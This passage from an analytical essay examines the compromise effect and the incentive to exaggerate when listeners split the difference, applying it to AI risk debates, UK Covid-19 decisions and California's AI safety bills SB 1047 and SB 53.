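|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | – | 21% |

The most expensive camera drew its buyers from the cheapest one, and the middle camera gained share. This is the *compromise effect*, in which an option gains share when it becomes the middle one. Simonson and Tversky explain it by proposing that people give disadvantages more weight than advantages of the same size. Each extreme has one large disadvantage (low quality or a high price), while the middle camera has only small ones.

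Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested 372 students with televisions, flats, calculators and other products. Options were on average 17.5 percentage points more popular when they were in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases. Even an unavailable option could change what students chose. In one test, they chose between a 12-hour calculator battery and a 14-hour one that was more likely to corrode. When the list also included an out-of-stock 10-hour battery, 66% chose the 12-hour one, compared with 40% when the out-of-stock battery lasted 16 hours.

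Simonson expected people to favour the middle more if they might have to justify their choice to others, which would help explain why the middle appeals to politicians. A pilot study supported this, but in the main study the difference was only 2.6 points and not statistically significant.

Later research has mostly confirmed the compromise effect, although its size varies a lot. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others, but the effect was weaker when they were trading price against quality. *Where are the context effects?*, which covers 23 papers, found that when a third option is added, the new middle option reliably gains on the original option at the opposite end, but its share of all choices rises only weakly. In the camera experiment, the middle camera's share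 rose by 7 points among all participants and by 22 points among those who chose one of the two original cameras.

Sometimes people avoid only one of the extremes. When Simonson and Tversky offered people a $40 cassette player and a $150 one, 51% chose the $40 player and 49% chose the $150 player. Adding a $65 player cut the $40 player's share to 9%, but the $150 player's share fell only to 43%. A new moderate proposal might similarly take most of the support from one extreme and little from the other.

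The compromise effect also depends on how the options are described. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024), in *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, found a robust effect when people compared laptops by processor speed in gigahertz and memory in gigabytes, but it mostly disappeared when the laptops had ratings on a single ten-point scale. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects and found that too few gave participants a real financial stake, although the compromise effect was one of the two with the most solid support.

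### From cameras to danger

Preferring the middle option isn't much of a mistake when buying a camera, because the right camera is whichever one suits the buyer. But the chance that AI will kill everyone doesn't rise because a newspaper interviews someone more pessimistic. A reader who raises their estimate after reading that interview, without learning anything from it, has made a mistake.

People do make this kind of mistake about facts. In one of the seven studies in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), 1,165 people saw an expert's forecast of the total score in a basketball game and then made their own. Their forecasts could differ from the expert's by at most six points plus the last digit of their phone number. Among people with a limit of six, 44% differed from the expert by at least six points, compared with 57% of those with a limit of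 15. They knew where the limit came from, so they could learn nothing about the game from it. The bonus scheme even gave people with the lower limit more reason to go all the way to it. A difference of six points apparently felt more extreme when it was the most they could choose.

The effect was modest. The averages were 3.90 and 4.36 points, counting any departure of more than six points as six. Still, it suggests how an extreme claim could influence people who don't believe it. An estimate of 10% is the most alarming position in a debate if nobody goes higher, but it sounds moderate once somebody else says 95%.

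Advocates may also benefit when several groups take an extreme position. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies with 9,671 participants, in which people chose more extreme products from larger ranges. The proposed explanation is that larger ranges have several extreme options, which makes each one seem less extreme. If this applies to politics, three organisations demanding a total ban on a technology would make a ban seem more normal than one organisation would. Moderates may be the easiest people to influence in such ways. *The Unthinking or Confident Extremist?* reports three studies with 6,767 participants, in which numbers supplied by the experimenters swayed political moderates more than people with extreme opinions.

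Choosing an AI policy is more like choosing a camera than estimating a probability is, because a policy trades safety against cost and speed, which have no common scale. Hayes and colleagues found a robust effect under these conditions. *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) found that people also judged a legal option more favourably when it was in the middle. In *Amos Tversky's contributions to legal scholarship*, Brest (2006) recalls that their experiments compared juries offered two grades of homicide with juries offered three, though the number of harsher charges available shouldn't affect whether a killing was manslaughter.

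Simonson and Tversky expect the middle to attract people less when they have well-established preferences. Most people know how they like their coffee but have never thought about how governments should license AI models, so the middle probably attracts them more on licensing.

### How splitting the difference rewards exaggeration

Averaging two honest guesses often works well, because the truth may lie between them. It works much less well if the guessers know the listener will average. Suppose a listener is deciding how strictly to regulate a technology, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a ban), and always takes the midpoint of two advocates' recommendations. Both advocates have studied the evidence, and Nina sincerely favours 20 while Omar sincerely favours 60.

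| | Nina says | Omar says | Listener chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Only Nina exaggerates | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Only Omar exaggerates | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Both exaggerate | 0 | 100 | 50 |

If Nina is honest, Omar can get exactly the result he wants by saying 100. Nina's best reply is to say 0. Neither can then do better by changing their own claim, so the listener ends up at 50.

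If new evidence persuaded Nina that 10 is right and Omar that 55 is, the listener would still choose 50. The result changes only if the evidence moves both advocates to the same side of 50. If one favoured 60 and the other 80, the one who favoured 60 would say 20, the other would say 100, and the listener would choose 60. So the evidence can affect the outcome, but the listener never learns most of what the advocates know.

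When the claims are probabilities, the two camps don't have equal room to exaggerate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the arithmetic mean of the two camps' estimates was about 10%. The sceptics could hardly have lowered it, because their own estimate was already close to zero, but the concerned group could have raised it to about 50% by saying 99%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the sceptics could have made the result zero by saying zero.

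Consulting more people helps if the listener takes the median. Suppose nine people favour 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50, 60 and 90. Their mean is 40 and their median is 35. If the person who favours 60 says 100 instead, the mean rises to about 44, but the median stays at 35. That person can move the median only by naming a figure below 35, which would move it further from 60. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that when the median decides, and people always prefer results closer to their own position, nobody can gain by misstating that position.

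An organised group can still influence the median by recruiting more voices, and with only two voices the median is just the midpoint between them. A programme that invites one optimist and one pessimist therefore gives its audience the kind of middle that is easiest to manipulate.

### Do arbitrators split the difference?

Labour disputes provide a real test, because an arbitrator may impose a settlement when a union and an employer can't agree on pay. Many people thought that arbitrators split the difference, which would give both sides a reason to hold out for extreme terms instead of bargaining. In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens proposed *final-offer arbitration*, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer in full. Major League Baseball uses it for salary disputes.

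Suppose the union asks for a 10% rise, the employer offers 2%, and the arbitrator privately thinks 5% would be fair. Splitting the difference gives 6%, and the union could have got 8% by asking for 14%. Under Stevens's rule, an arbitrator who picks the offer closer to 5% will choose the employer's 2%. The union would have done better to ask for 7%, which is closer to 5% than the employer's offer.

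Awards near the midpoint don't prove that arbitrators split the difference. If the two sides guess what the arbitrator will consider fair and place their offers equally far above and below it, the award will be near the midpoint even if the arbitrator ignores both offers. Farber and Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, avoided this problem by giving practising arbitrators 25 hypothetical cases. The arbitrators took some account of the offers but gave more weight to the facts, especially as the offers moved further apart. Under final-offer rules, they chose the offer closer to the award they considered appropriate.

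Exaggerating gains a side much less if the arbitrator relies more on the facts when the offers are far apart. Suppose the arbitrator who thinks 5% is fair gives equal weight to that figure and the midpoint of the offers. Offers of 2% and 10% then lead to an award of 5.5%. If the union asks for 20% instead, the midpoint rises to 11%, and equal weights would give an award of 8%. But if the arbitrator responds to the wider gap by giving the 5% figure 90% of the weight, the award is only 5.6%.

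Bloom, in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a different set of decisions. Those arbitrators tended to split the difference and showed almost no sign of considering the facts. But much of the variation in their awards remained unexplained, so the midpoint did not reliably predict individual awards. The two studies do not settle how often arbitrators split the difference, but they show that experienced arbitrators can decide cases without doing so.

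Farber and Bazerman's arbitrators could resist exaggeration because they could form their own view of a fair award from the facts. Most people who follow the AI debate have no comparable estimate of the risk, so they can't tell which camp's claim is further from the truth or use the final-offer rule to punish the camp that exaggerates more.

### When radicals help moderates

An extreme group can also change how the public sees the moderates on its own side. The moderates may seem reasonable by comparison, or the public may lump them in with the radicals. The sociologist Herbert Haines called these *radical flank effects*. In a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement, he found that outside funding for moderate organisations grew as other groups became more radical in the 1960s. Donors may have wanted to strengthen the moderates, but growing sympathy for the cause could also explain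 part of the increase.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in 2022 in two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied the description of a more radical group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical and supported them more, but a radical agenda did not have this effect.

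This is discouraging for anyone who hopes extreme statements will make moderate ones more acceptable. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99% so that colleagues can comfortably say 10% is expressing a radical opinion, not using a radical tactic. The experiments also measured support for groups, and people can support a group without believing its forecasts.

Radical tactics can harm the wider cause too. In 2020 Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported that extreme protests, such as blocking motorways and vandalising property, reduced support for the movements behind them. A moderate group could therefore gain support relative to its radical allies even as the movement as a whole loses support. People in AI safety disagree about whether alarming statements helped their cause or provoked a backlash.

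### The tug-of-war defence

Some people think exaggeration on both sides is good for public debate. In Not Boring's *Narrative Tug-of-War* (2023), the technology writer Packy McCormick compares ideological disputes to a tug-of-war and tells readers to watch "the knot in the middle", where ideas become policy. Neither team expects everyone to adopt its position. Each only has to shift what people consider acceptable, much as a software company lists a $7,000 plan to make its $69 plan look cheap.

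McCormick's main example is the quarrel between "EA" (effective altruism, his shorthand for people worried about AI risk) and "e/acc" (effective accelerationism). Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for a halt to large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centres. The investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto that listed "risk management" and "tech ethics" among the names under which people attack technology. McCormick thinks both positions sound absurd in isolation but together allow for more nuanced positions between them. His example of a good middle is d/acc, a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, to keep building technology but favour the kinds that protect people.

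The central idea of d/acc is older than the quarrel between the two extremes. Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 for developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, about twenty years before e/acc existed. A fierce quarrel does attract attention, which gives people a reason to work out alternatives, and this one may have won the idea a larger audience. Andreessen and a co-founder of e/acc both shared Buterin's essay, although it disagreed with parts of their philosophy.

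McCormick's account also gives little reason to expect the knot to stop in a good place. The stronger team wins a tug-of-war, and in politics strength comes partly from money and publicity. McCormick, who supports the techno-optimists, says the contest is unfair because rules are hard to repeal, so supporters of regulation need to win only once while their opponents have to keep pulling. A Not Boring reader replied that the contest is unfair to the other side, since a single rogue AI could end it, while the people trying to prevent one may have to succeed for decades. If either is right, the midpoint between the two sides is not neutral.

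McCormick acknowledges that some advocates at the extremes mean exactly what they say. Treating Yudkowsky's essay as an opening bid lets readers discount it without asking whether its arguments are sound. Another reader complained that McCormick sets aside the technical question of when AI would cause human extinction and assumes that the middle position is right. A third shared that assumption, writing that "the only solution is somewhere in the middle of the two extremes".

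Opposed advocates can be useful under better rules. Courts rely on them, and there each side can challenge the other's evidence, witnesses can go to prison for lying, and the jury is free to accept one side's case completely. Hostile arguments on social media have none of these safeguards.

### The middle as a defence against manipulation

Preferring the middle is still a reasonable precaution for a listener who can't judge the evidence. Simonson describes the middle option as probably the safest choice for someone unsure what others want, because it has the smallest maximum error. If the right level of regulation is somewhere between 20 and 60, a listener who chooses 40 can't miss by more than 20, while one who sides with Nina or Omar could miss by 40. Averaging also limits the damage a single dishonest advocate can do. If Omar overstates his view by 30 points, a listener who averages goes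 15 points too far, while one who trusts him goes the full 30.

The range of options can also contain information. *Extending Compromise Models* summarises a 1997 theory by Drazen Prelec, Birger Wernerfelt and Florian Zettelmeyer that the compromise effect may be rational. Shoppers are often unsure what they want but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's, and they can use a shop's range to infer what other people buy. Someone of average build who knows nothing about a foreign brand's sizes is sensible to buy a medium. Similarly, a voter with fairly typical values might be sensible to support a policy near the middle. But this works only if the range reflects what people want or know, so it fails if the company added the $7,000 plan just to sell the $69 one.

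A listener worried about manipulation should therefore use the middle of a broad survey of informed people instead of the midpoint between two campaigners. Discounting whatever sounds extreme is riskier, because it also discounts accurate warnings. If pessimists usually double their estimates, a sensible listener may learn to halve them. When an honest newcomer then says 20%, the listener takes it to mean 10%, and the newcomer has to say 40% to be understood as meaning 20%.

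## Covid-19: alarm, reassurance and the cost of waiting

In early 2020, governments had to decide how seriously to take a new virus while infections were growing exponentially. People who disagreed about the danger usually also disagreed about when to act, and a compromise on timing can do much more harm than it seems to.

### Paranoia and fatalism

On 26 January 2020, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, in *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*, called for early limits on people's movements. They thought the first figures understated the danger. A few "superspreaders" cause many of the infections, so an average based on the first cases is likely to be too low. Deaths also lag behind infections. Because nobody yet knew much about the virus, they favoured a measure that would slow it whatever its properties.

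Parts of the note were too pessimistic. Early death rates were also too high, because doctors mostly tested people who were already very ill. The note also warns that failing to limit movement will "eventually cost everything", because repeated exposure to a chance of ruin ends in ruin. That reasoning applies to any fixed chance, however tiny, so it can't show how much to give up because of one outbreak. The case for acting while there are few infections doesn't depend on this reasoning.

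The note ends by describing two opposite mistakes: calling caution "paranoia" and believing "that nothing can be done". People who make the first think the danger is trivial and those who make the second think it is unstoppable, but both do nothing, and someone halfway between them would probably do nothing too.

Much of the reassurance came from comparisons with earlier diseases. According to Today in the Markets, Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, later told the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry that his government had relied on a "fallacious inductive logic" based on SARS and MERS. Others compared the virus to influenza. On 9 March, Donald Trump pointed out that flu had killed 37,000 Americans the previous year and the coronavirus only 22. Both numbers were fair, but within six weeks the coronavirus had killed more than 37,000 Americans.

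Officials also said publicly that they feared over-reacting. In a speech on 3 February, Johnson warned of a panic that would go beyond what was medically rational. On 9 March, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said that people might tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early.

These fears weren't foolish, since most alarms about new diseases don't lead to a global disaster. Suppose acting early on an alarm costs £5 billion, and saves £100 billion if the alarm is real. If one alarm in ten is real, acting on all ten costs £50 billion and saves £100 billion. If only one in fifty is real, acting on all fifty costs £250 billion to save the same amount. As with the quantile rule for the height of a wall, the right response depends on the probabilities and on which mistake costs more.

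### What a week's delay does

Suppose a country has 1,000 new infections a day and the number doubles every three days. One camp wants to act today and the other wants to wait two weeks.

| Day the country acts | New infections that day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 5,000 |
| 14 | 25,000 |
| 21 | 128,000 |

If infections double every three days, waiting a week multiplies them about fivefold (2^(7/3)). A country with 1,000 infections would have about 25,000 after two weeks, and would reach the midpoint, 13,000, on about day 11. A compromise on day 7 therefore avoids most of the extra infections, although the country would still have five times as many as if it had acted at once. But if the same dispute recurs on day 7, and the country again compromises by waiting another week, it will act on day 14.

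Delay can also lengthen the restrictions. If a lockdown halves infections every two weeks, a country that starts it on day 7 will need about 33 days to get back to 1,000 a day. Avoiding a week of lockdown at the start therefore adds more than a month at the end. If Whitty was right that people tire of restrictions, the longer lockdown was a reason to act sooner.

Deaths lag behind infections, so the harm from waiting is hard to notice in death counts. Suppose the virus kills 1% of the people it infects, about three weeks after infection. A country with ten deaths today had about 1,000 new infections a day three weeks ago. If infections have doubled every three days since then, it now has 128,000 a day. About 1,280 of the people infected today will die, compared with the ten who died today.

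The result depends heavily on the growth rate. On 16 March, Johnson said cases could double every five or six days. If doubling takes six days, a week's delay multiplies infections by only 2.2. Two people could agree on how deadly the virus was and still disagree about how urgently to act, because they differed on how fast it was spreading.

### Would acting a week earlier have halved the deaths?

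The UK government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March 2020 and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. The Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on these decisions in its *Module 2 Report* in November 2025. Hallett sums up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and calls February 2020 "a lost month". She concludes that by late March the governments had no choice but to impose a lockdown because of their own earlier failures.

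The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) attributes about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, 48% of first-wave deaths, to the last week's delay. The 48% comes from evidence by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and a 2021 paper by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London and elsewhere. Knock and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to data on hospitals, deaths and care homes, then reran it with earlier restrictions. Modelled deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400). The model therefore implies roughly 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths, if its assumptions are right.

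In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (February 2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the Inquiry's summary for claiming that modelling had "established" this figure. The regulator also reported that Ferguson had confirmed the model moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, whereas the Inquiry's summary had attributed all the benefit to the earlier lockdown.

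In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive, but replied that the confusion over the voluntary measures "does not change the position". The confusion doesn't affect the Inquiry's broad finding that governments should have acted sooner, but it does affect the choice between advice and compulsion on 16 March. The model moved the dates of both, so it can't show how many lives an earlier legal order alone would have saved.

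Other critics reject the estimate more thoroughly. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson of Oxford argue that it rests on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading and how people would have behaved. They also object that a scenario isn't a prediction, and that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed, replicated study. They are right about the assumptions. But Knock's paper appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Science Translational Medicine*, and the claim that an earlier lockdown would have saved few lives is also untestable.

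The estimate is also lower than simple arithmetic would suggest. If infections doubled every three days, acting a week earlier would have cut them by about 80%. In the model, deaths fall by 48%, which corresponds to a doubling time of about a week. The true figure could be higher or lower than 23,000.

Connah says the Inquiry relied on "the consensus of the evidence before it", but that consensus would be less informative if the choice of witnesses was one-sided. In Collateral Global's *Analysis of UK Covid Inquiry*, a group of British academics accuse the Inquiry of bias, and UnHerd (2025) complains that it ignored peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths. However, the witnesses included the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, a strong critic of lockdowns. In allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, he distrusts the 23,000 figure but says the Inquiry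 was justified in saying the lockdown should have come a week earlier, because most witnesses thought so.

### Milder measures need an earlier start

Hallett does not recommend lockdowns. She thinks that if the governments had acted earlier, with restrictions short of a stay-at-home order, the lockdown might have been shorter, and "conceivably" unnecessary. Woolhouse agrees that earlier action can be less drastic.

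This is possible even though the virus is no less contagious early on. Suppose each infected person infects three others. Cutting contacts by two-thirds reduces that to one, which keeps daily infections level. At 1,000 infections a day, a country may be able to tolerate that for months. At 25,000 a day, its hospitals may collapse unless infections fall, which requires stricter measures. But if the milder measures only halve contacts, each person still infects 1.5 others, so infections keep growing and the country has only postponed its lockdown.

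It isn't clear which of these would have happened in England. Knock and colleagues found that only the national lockdown consistently kept the reproduction number below one, which is evidence against the milder option. But the voluntary measures had only a week to work before the lockdown replaced them. Hallett points out that starting earlier would have given the governments time to find out whether they were enough.

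A moderate policy may therefore have been possible in February or early March, but only for a government willing to look alarmist. Woolhouse was pressing for urgent action in mid-January 2020, when few others were, and has since argued that the lockdown was a failure of public health policy, so his views don't fit on a single scale from alarm to reassurance.

### Two poles in the autumn

By September 2020 infections were rising again, and Johnson held a meeting to hear different views. In his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he writes that John Edmunds and Angela McLean represented "the more conventional epidemiological view", while Heneghan and Sunetra Gupta presented "two opposing views". Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, described his country's approach, which Johnson suspected was less different from Britain's than some claimed. Edmunds wanted a fast,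 large response.

SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, had suggested a short "circuit breaker" lockdown to bring infections down. On 22 September Johnson instead told pubs in England to close at 10 p.m. and asked people to work from home if they could. Regional tiers of restrictions followed in October, then a national lockdown on 5 November. Hallett judges that measures such as the tiers and the "rule of six", which limited the size of gatherings, were unlikely to work. She also judges that a circuit breaker in September might have made the November lockdown shorter, milder or conceivably unnecessary.

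Critics of circuit breakers can fairly object that infections start growing again when they end. Suppose infections double every two weeks, and a two-week circuit breaker halves them instead. Infections are then a quarter of what they would have been, which delays the epidemic by 28 days. The value of that delay depends on how people use it, and extra time was very valuable that autumn because vaccination began in December. Wales tried a circuit breaker in late October, but Hallett thinks that was too late to reduce transmission much.

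On 4 October, Gupta, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff published the Great Barrington Declaration. They proposed "focused protection", which meant shielding vulnerable people while everyone else returned to normal life and built up immunity by catching the virus. Later that month, other scientists replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, which rejected the plan as dangerous and called for controlling the virus until vaccines arrived.

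The memorandum's signatories also acknowledged that lockdowns did serious harm, and they wanted to keep infections low partly to avoid more lockdowns. They weren't proposing permanent lockdown, which would have been the true opposite of returning to normal. The two documents were therefore not opposite extremes, although people often treated them that way and assumed that a sensible policy lay somewhere between them.

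The evidence was better than in spring and supported each side on different points. The Declaration was right that the risk was far greater for the old than for the young, but its plan required keeping the virus away from the old while it spread through everyone else. Even if shielding had worked remarkably well and protected 90% of the UK's 12 million people over 65, 60,000 would have died if the virus had killed 5% of the other 1.2 million. The policies Britain followed were hardly safe either, since more than 80,000 people died of Covid between September 2020 and the following April.

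The prospect of a vaccine made the stakes unequal. Several vaccines were in late-stage trials, so someone who avoided infection until the spring had a good chance of never becoming seriously ill. Without that prospect, postponing an infection might only have delayed a death.

Lockdowns also did great harm. In *Witness Statement of Professor Sunetra Gupta* (2023), Gupta says she was and remains critical of them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023) includes a list of consequences: more mental illness, damage to a generation's education, untreated disease, greater inequality and a 10% fall in GDP in 2020. The legal restrictions did not cause all of this, because frightened people stay away from shops and hospitals anyway. But a government that counted only Covid deaths would have missed most of this harm.

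School closures are the best example. The virus killed very few children, so closing schools mainly protected adults, while children suffered most of the harm. Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen compared Dutch pupils' test results before and after an eight-week closure in 2020. Pupils made little or no progress at home and lost about a fifth of a school year, with losses up to 60% larger among children whose parents had less education. The Netherlands had excellent internet access and a short closure, so pupils in many other countries probably lost more. Hallett found that none of the UK's governments had properly examined what closing schools would do to children.

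Someone could therefore reasonably have wanted stricter rules for pubs in September and looser rules for schools throughout. Their views would average out to a moderate position, but half-closing both pubs and schools would have been a poor substitute for what they wanted. England's November lockdown closed pubs but kept schools open.

### Why the governments waited

Aiming for the middle probably explains little of the delay in spring. Different parties led the four governments, but all four underestimated the threat, which suggests a shared problem. Hallett blames misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. Testing and contact tracing were also inadequate. Whitty, in the BBC's *Between emergencies, you have to kind of elbow your way in*, compares working without fast and reliable data to "driving in the dark". A mid-March note quoted in the BBC's *The private notes and secret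 documents that tell the inside story* reads "WE ARE NOT READY".

The scientific advice contributed too. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* describes a part of the Inquiry's report headed "Flawed scientific advice", which covers the period up to 14 and 15 March. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, also finds that because several teams gave behavioural advice, sometimes nobody was clearly accountable for it, as with the claim about "fatigue".

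Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the autumn failures, because by then scientists understood the virus much better, data were arriving faster and everyone had seen the first wave. Hallett therefore calls the repeated failures "inexcusable". Politics explains more of what went wrong. The BBC reports her finding that Downing Street had a "toxic and chaotic" culture, and she describes political disputes that made decisions in Northern Ireland incoherent. According to Newswav's *Johnson says Covid inquiry that criticised chaos in his government muddled*, Johnson has dismissed the report as "muddled" and says those involved were doing their best.

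The symmetric-extremes framing could have had more influence in September, when Johnson heard opposing experts, then chose measures between their recommendations. But he also had economic and political reasons to avoid a second lockdown, and he might have made the same choice after hearing only from Edmunds. Inviting Gupta and Heneghan was not false balance, because the harms of restrictions were really in dispute.

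Woolhouse thinks advisers gave the government too few options. The government didn't want another lockdown, and he says its advisers had become reluctant to suggest anything else. He would have liked more attention to mass testing, local restrictions and "cocooning", which means keeping the people around vulnerable people free of the virus. Not all of these would have worked everywhere, but Scotland avoided a national lockdown that autumn by quickly imposing strict local measures. Hallett recommends that advisory groups include a wider range of views and offer governments options. A list of options with the likely effects of each would have helped Johnson more than a debate between two camps.

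### Is fear of AI a new Covid panic?

Some critics of AI regulation draw the opposite lesson from the pandemic. Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with threats from AI. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) calls for "a pause on the AI panic" instead of a pause on AI.

Covid is a poor example of a baseless fear. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, which describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of mistaken panics, recalls a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and says that Covid killed seven million. The forecast was much closer than CSIS suggests, because seven million is only the number of reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, despite vaccines and the most extensive restrictions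 in living memory.

The comparison is better as a warning about how frightened governments behave. In the Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Roger Bate argues that institutions reward overconfidence, that admitting errors becomes damaging, and that governments rarely give up extraordinary powers willingly. School closures support his point about errors. His point about powers is less convincing for Britain, where the last restrictions ended in 2022, although two years is a long time for emergency rules.

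Lind's article also includes the line "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", and Hallett's findings support this. In March 2020 none of the four governments had a plan for leaving lockdown, and they had barely considered its side effects. But they had to rush because they had wasted February. If AI could become dangerous quickly, the way to avoid rushed rules is to work out in advance what the rules would be and what would trigger them. Governments would lose little by preparing this way if the danger never came.

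Relying on existing law has drawbacks. The UK government used existing public health legislation to respond to Covid. This let it act quickly, but Hallett found that it also fragmented decisions, weakened parliamentary scrutiny and confused the public. Lind cites Lina Khan in support of existing law, but in the post he quotes, she also says "we can and must pursue any new efforts" alongside enforcing it. Prosecuting a company after its product has hurt people can deter others, but nobody would be left to prosecute after an extinction.

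We can't infer from the pandemic whether AI is likely to cause a comparable disaster. By February 2020 scientists had the virus's genome, case and death counts, and centuries of experience with epidemics. No such record exists for superintelligence. Governments also restricted the daily lives of whole populations during the pandemic, whereas rules for the most advanced AI models would fall mainly on a few companies. An unnecessary AI rule would therefore do a different kind of harm, mostly by delaying useful technology, and anyone arguing about AI policy has to weigh that harm against the danger.

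## The framing in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to 2026, politicians and company leaders weighed the dangers of AI against the harm that rules might do, and many of them called their conclusion a balance or a middle way. Their laws, essays and posts are dated, so we can check which positions each of them stood between and whether that middle shifted over time.

### California's veto and its second attempt

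In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced AI to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they controlled caused harm. It would also have required them to be able to switch those models off. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

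In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that regulating such a young technology would require "a delicate balance", and he placed himself between two groups. He agreed with Wiener that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

His reasons for the veto don't depend on this positioning. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to large models even when they were doing something basic. Both objections reject size as the test of danger, and the first is an argument for covering more models.

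Newsom also wanted any law to follow from an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. This is reasonable, but it conflicts somewhat with his promise not to wait for a catastrophe, because there is usually little evidence for an unprecedented danger until it arrives.

Like the governor, the bill's supporters presented their own position as the moderate one. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, called it "urgent and common sense" and the veto a dangerous gamble. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also supported the bill, wrote that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

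After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most advanced models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025. In their final report, in June, the experts called for "targeted interventions", and Tech Policy Press reports that Wiener's office then changed the bill to "more closely align" with the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

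"This legislation strikes that balance," Governor Newsom said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It also lets the attorney general's office seek penalties from companies that don't comply.

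The objection Newsom emphasised a year earlier could also be made against SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, even though any of them might build a small but dangerous model. The much bigger change was in how much the law demands of the companies it covers, which is now mainly disclosure. A defender could say that a law promising only disclosure gives less false security. Still, the comparison suggests that the burden on companies affected the outcome at least as much as the choice of which models to cover.

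KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, gives a less flattering explanation. KQED reports that SB 1047 had alarmed prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, who were worried about antagonizing Big Tech. In Gutierrez's *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, Newsom says the state worked with the companies without "submitting to industry".

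The dated documents show that Newsom commissioned a report after the veto and that Wiener changed his bill to match it. Newsom (2025) wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* that he had sought the report "in pursuit of this balance", by which he mostly meant encouraging innovation while protecting the public. Nearly everyone wants some of both, and weighing them doesn't require believing that the truth lies between two camps.

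We can only infer that the symmetric-extremes framing changed the law's content. Newsom could have chosen a weaker law because of industry pressure, or because the experts persuaded him, and then described it as balanced. Successive drafts with a reason for each change would help distinguish these explanations. The framing had some influence if a provision was dropped because critics called it extreme, but probably not if it was dropped because its estimated costs were too high.

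SB 1047 may also have helped its successor, SB 53, by making it look moderate, as an expensive camera makes a mid-priced one look sensible. SB 53 was a compromise between SB 1047 and no law at all, but without SB 1047 it would have been the boldest proposal around, since Newsom called it the first law of its kind in the country. The state Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that a weaker bill draws less opposition.

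In 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess the dangers of AI systems, according to the California State Senate's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

### The Goldilocks argument

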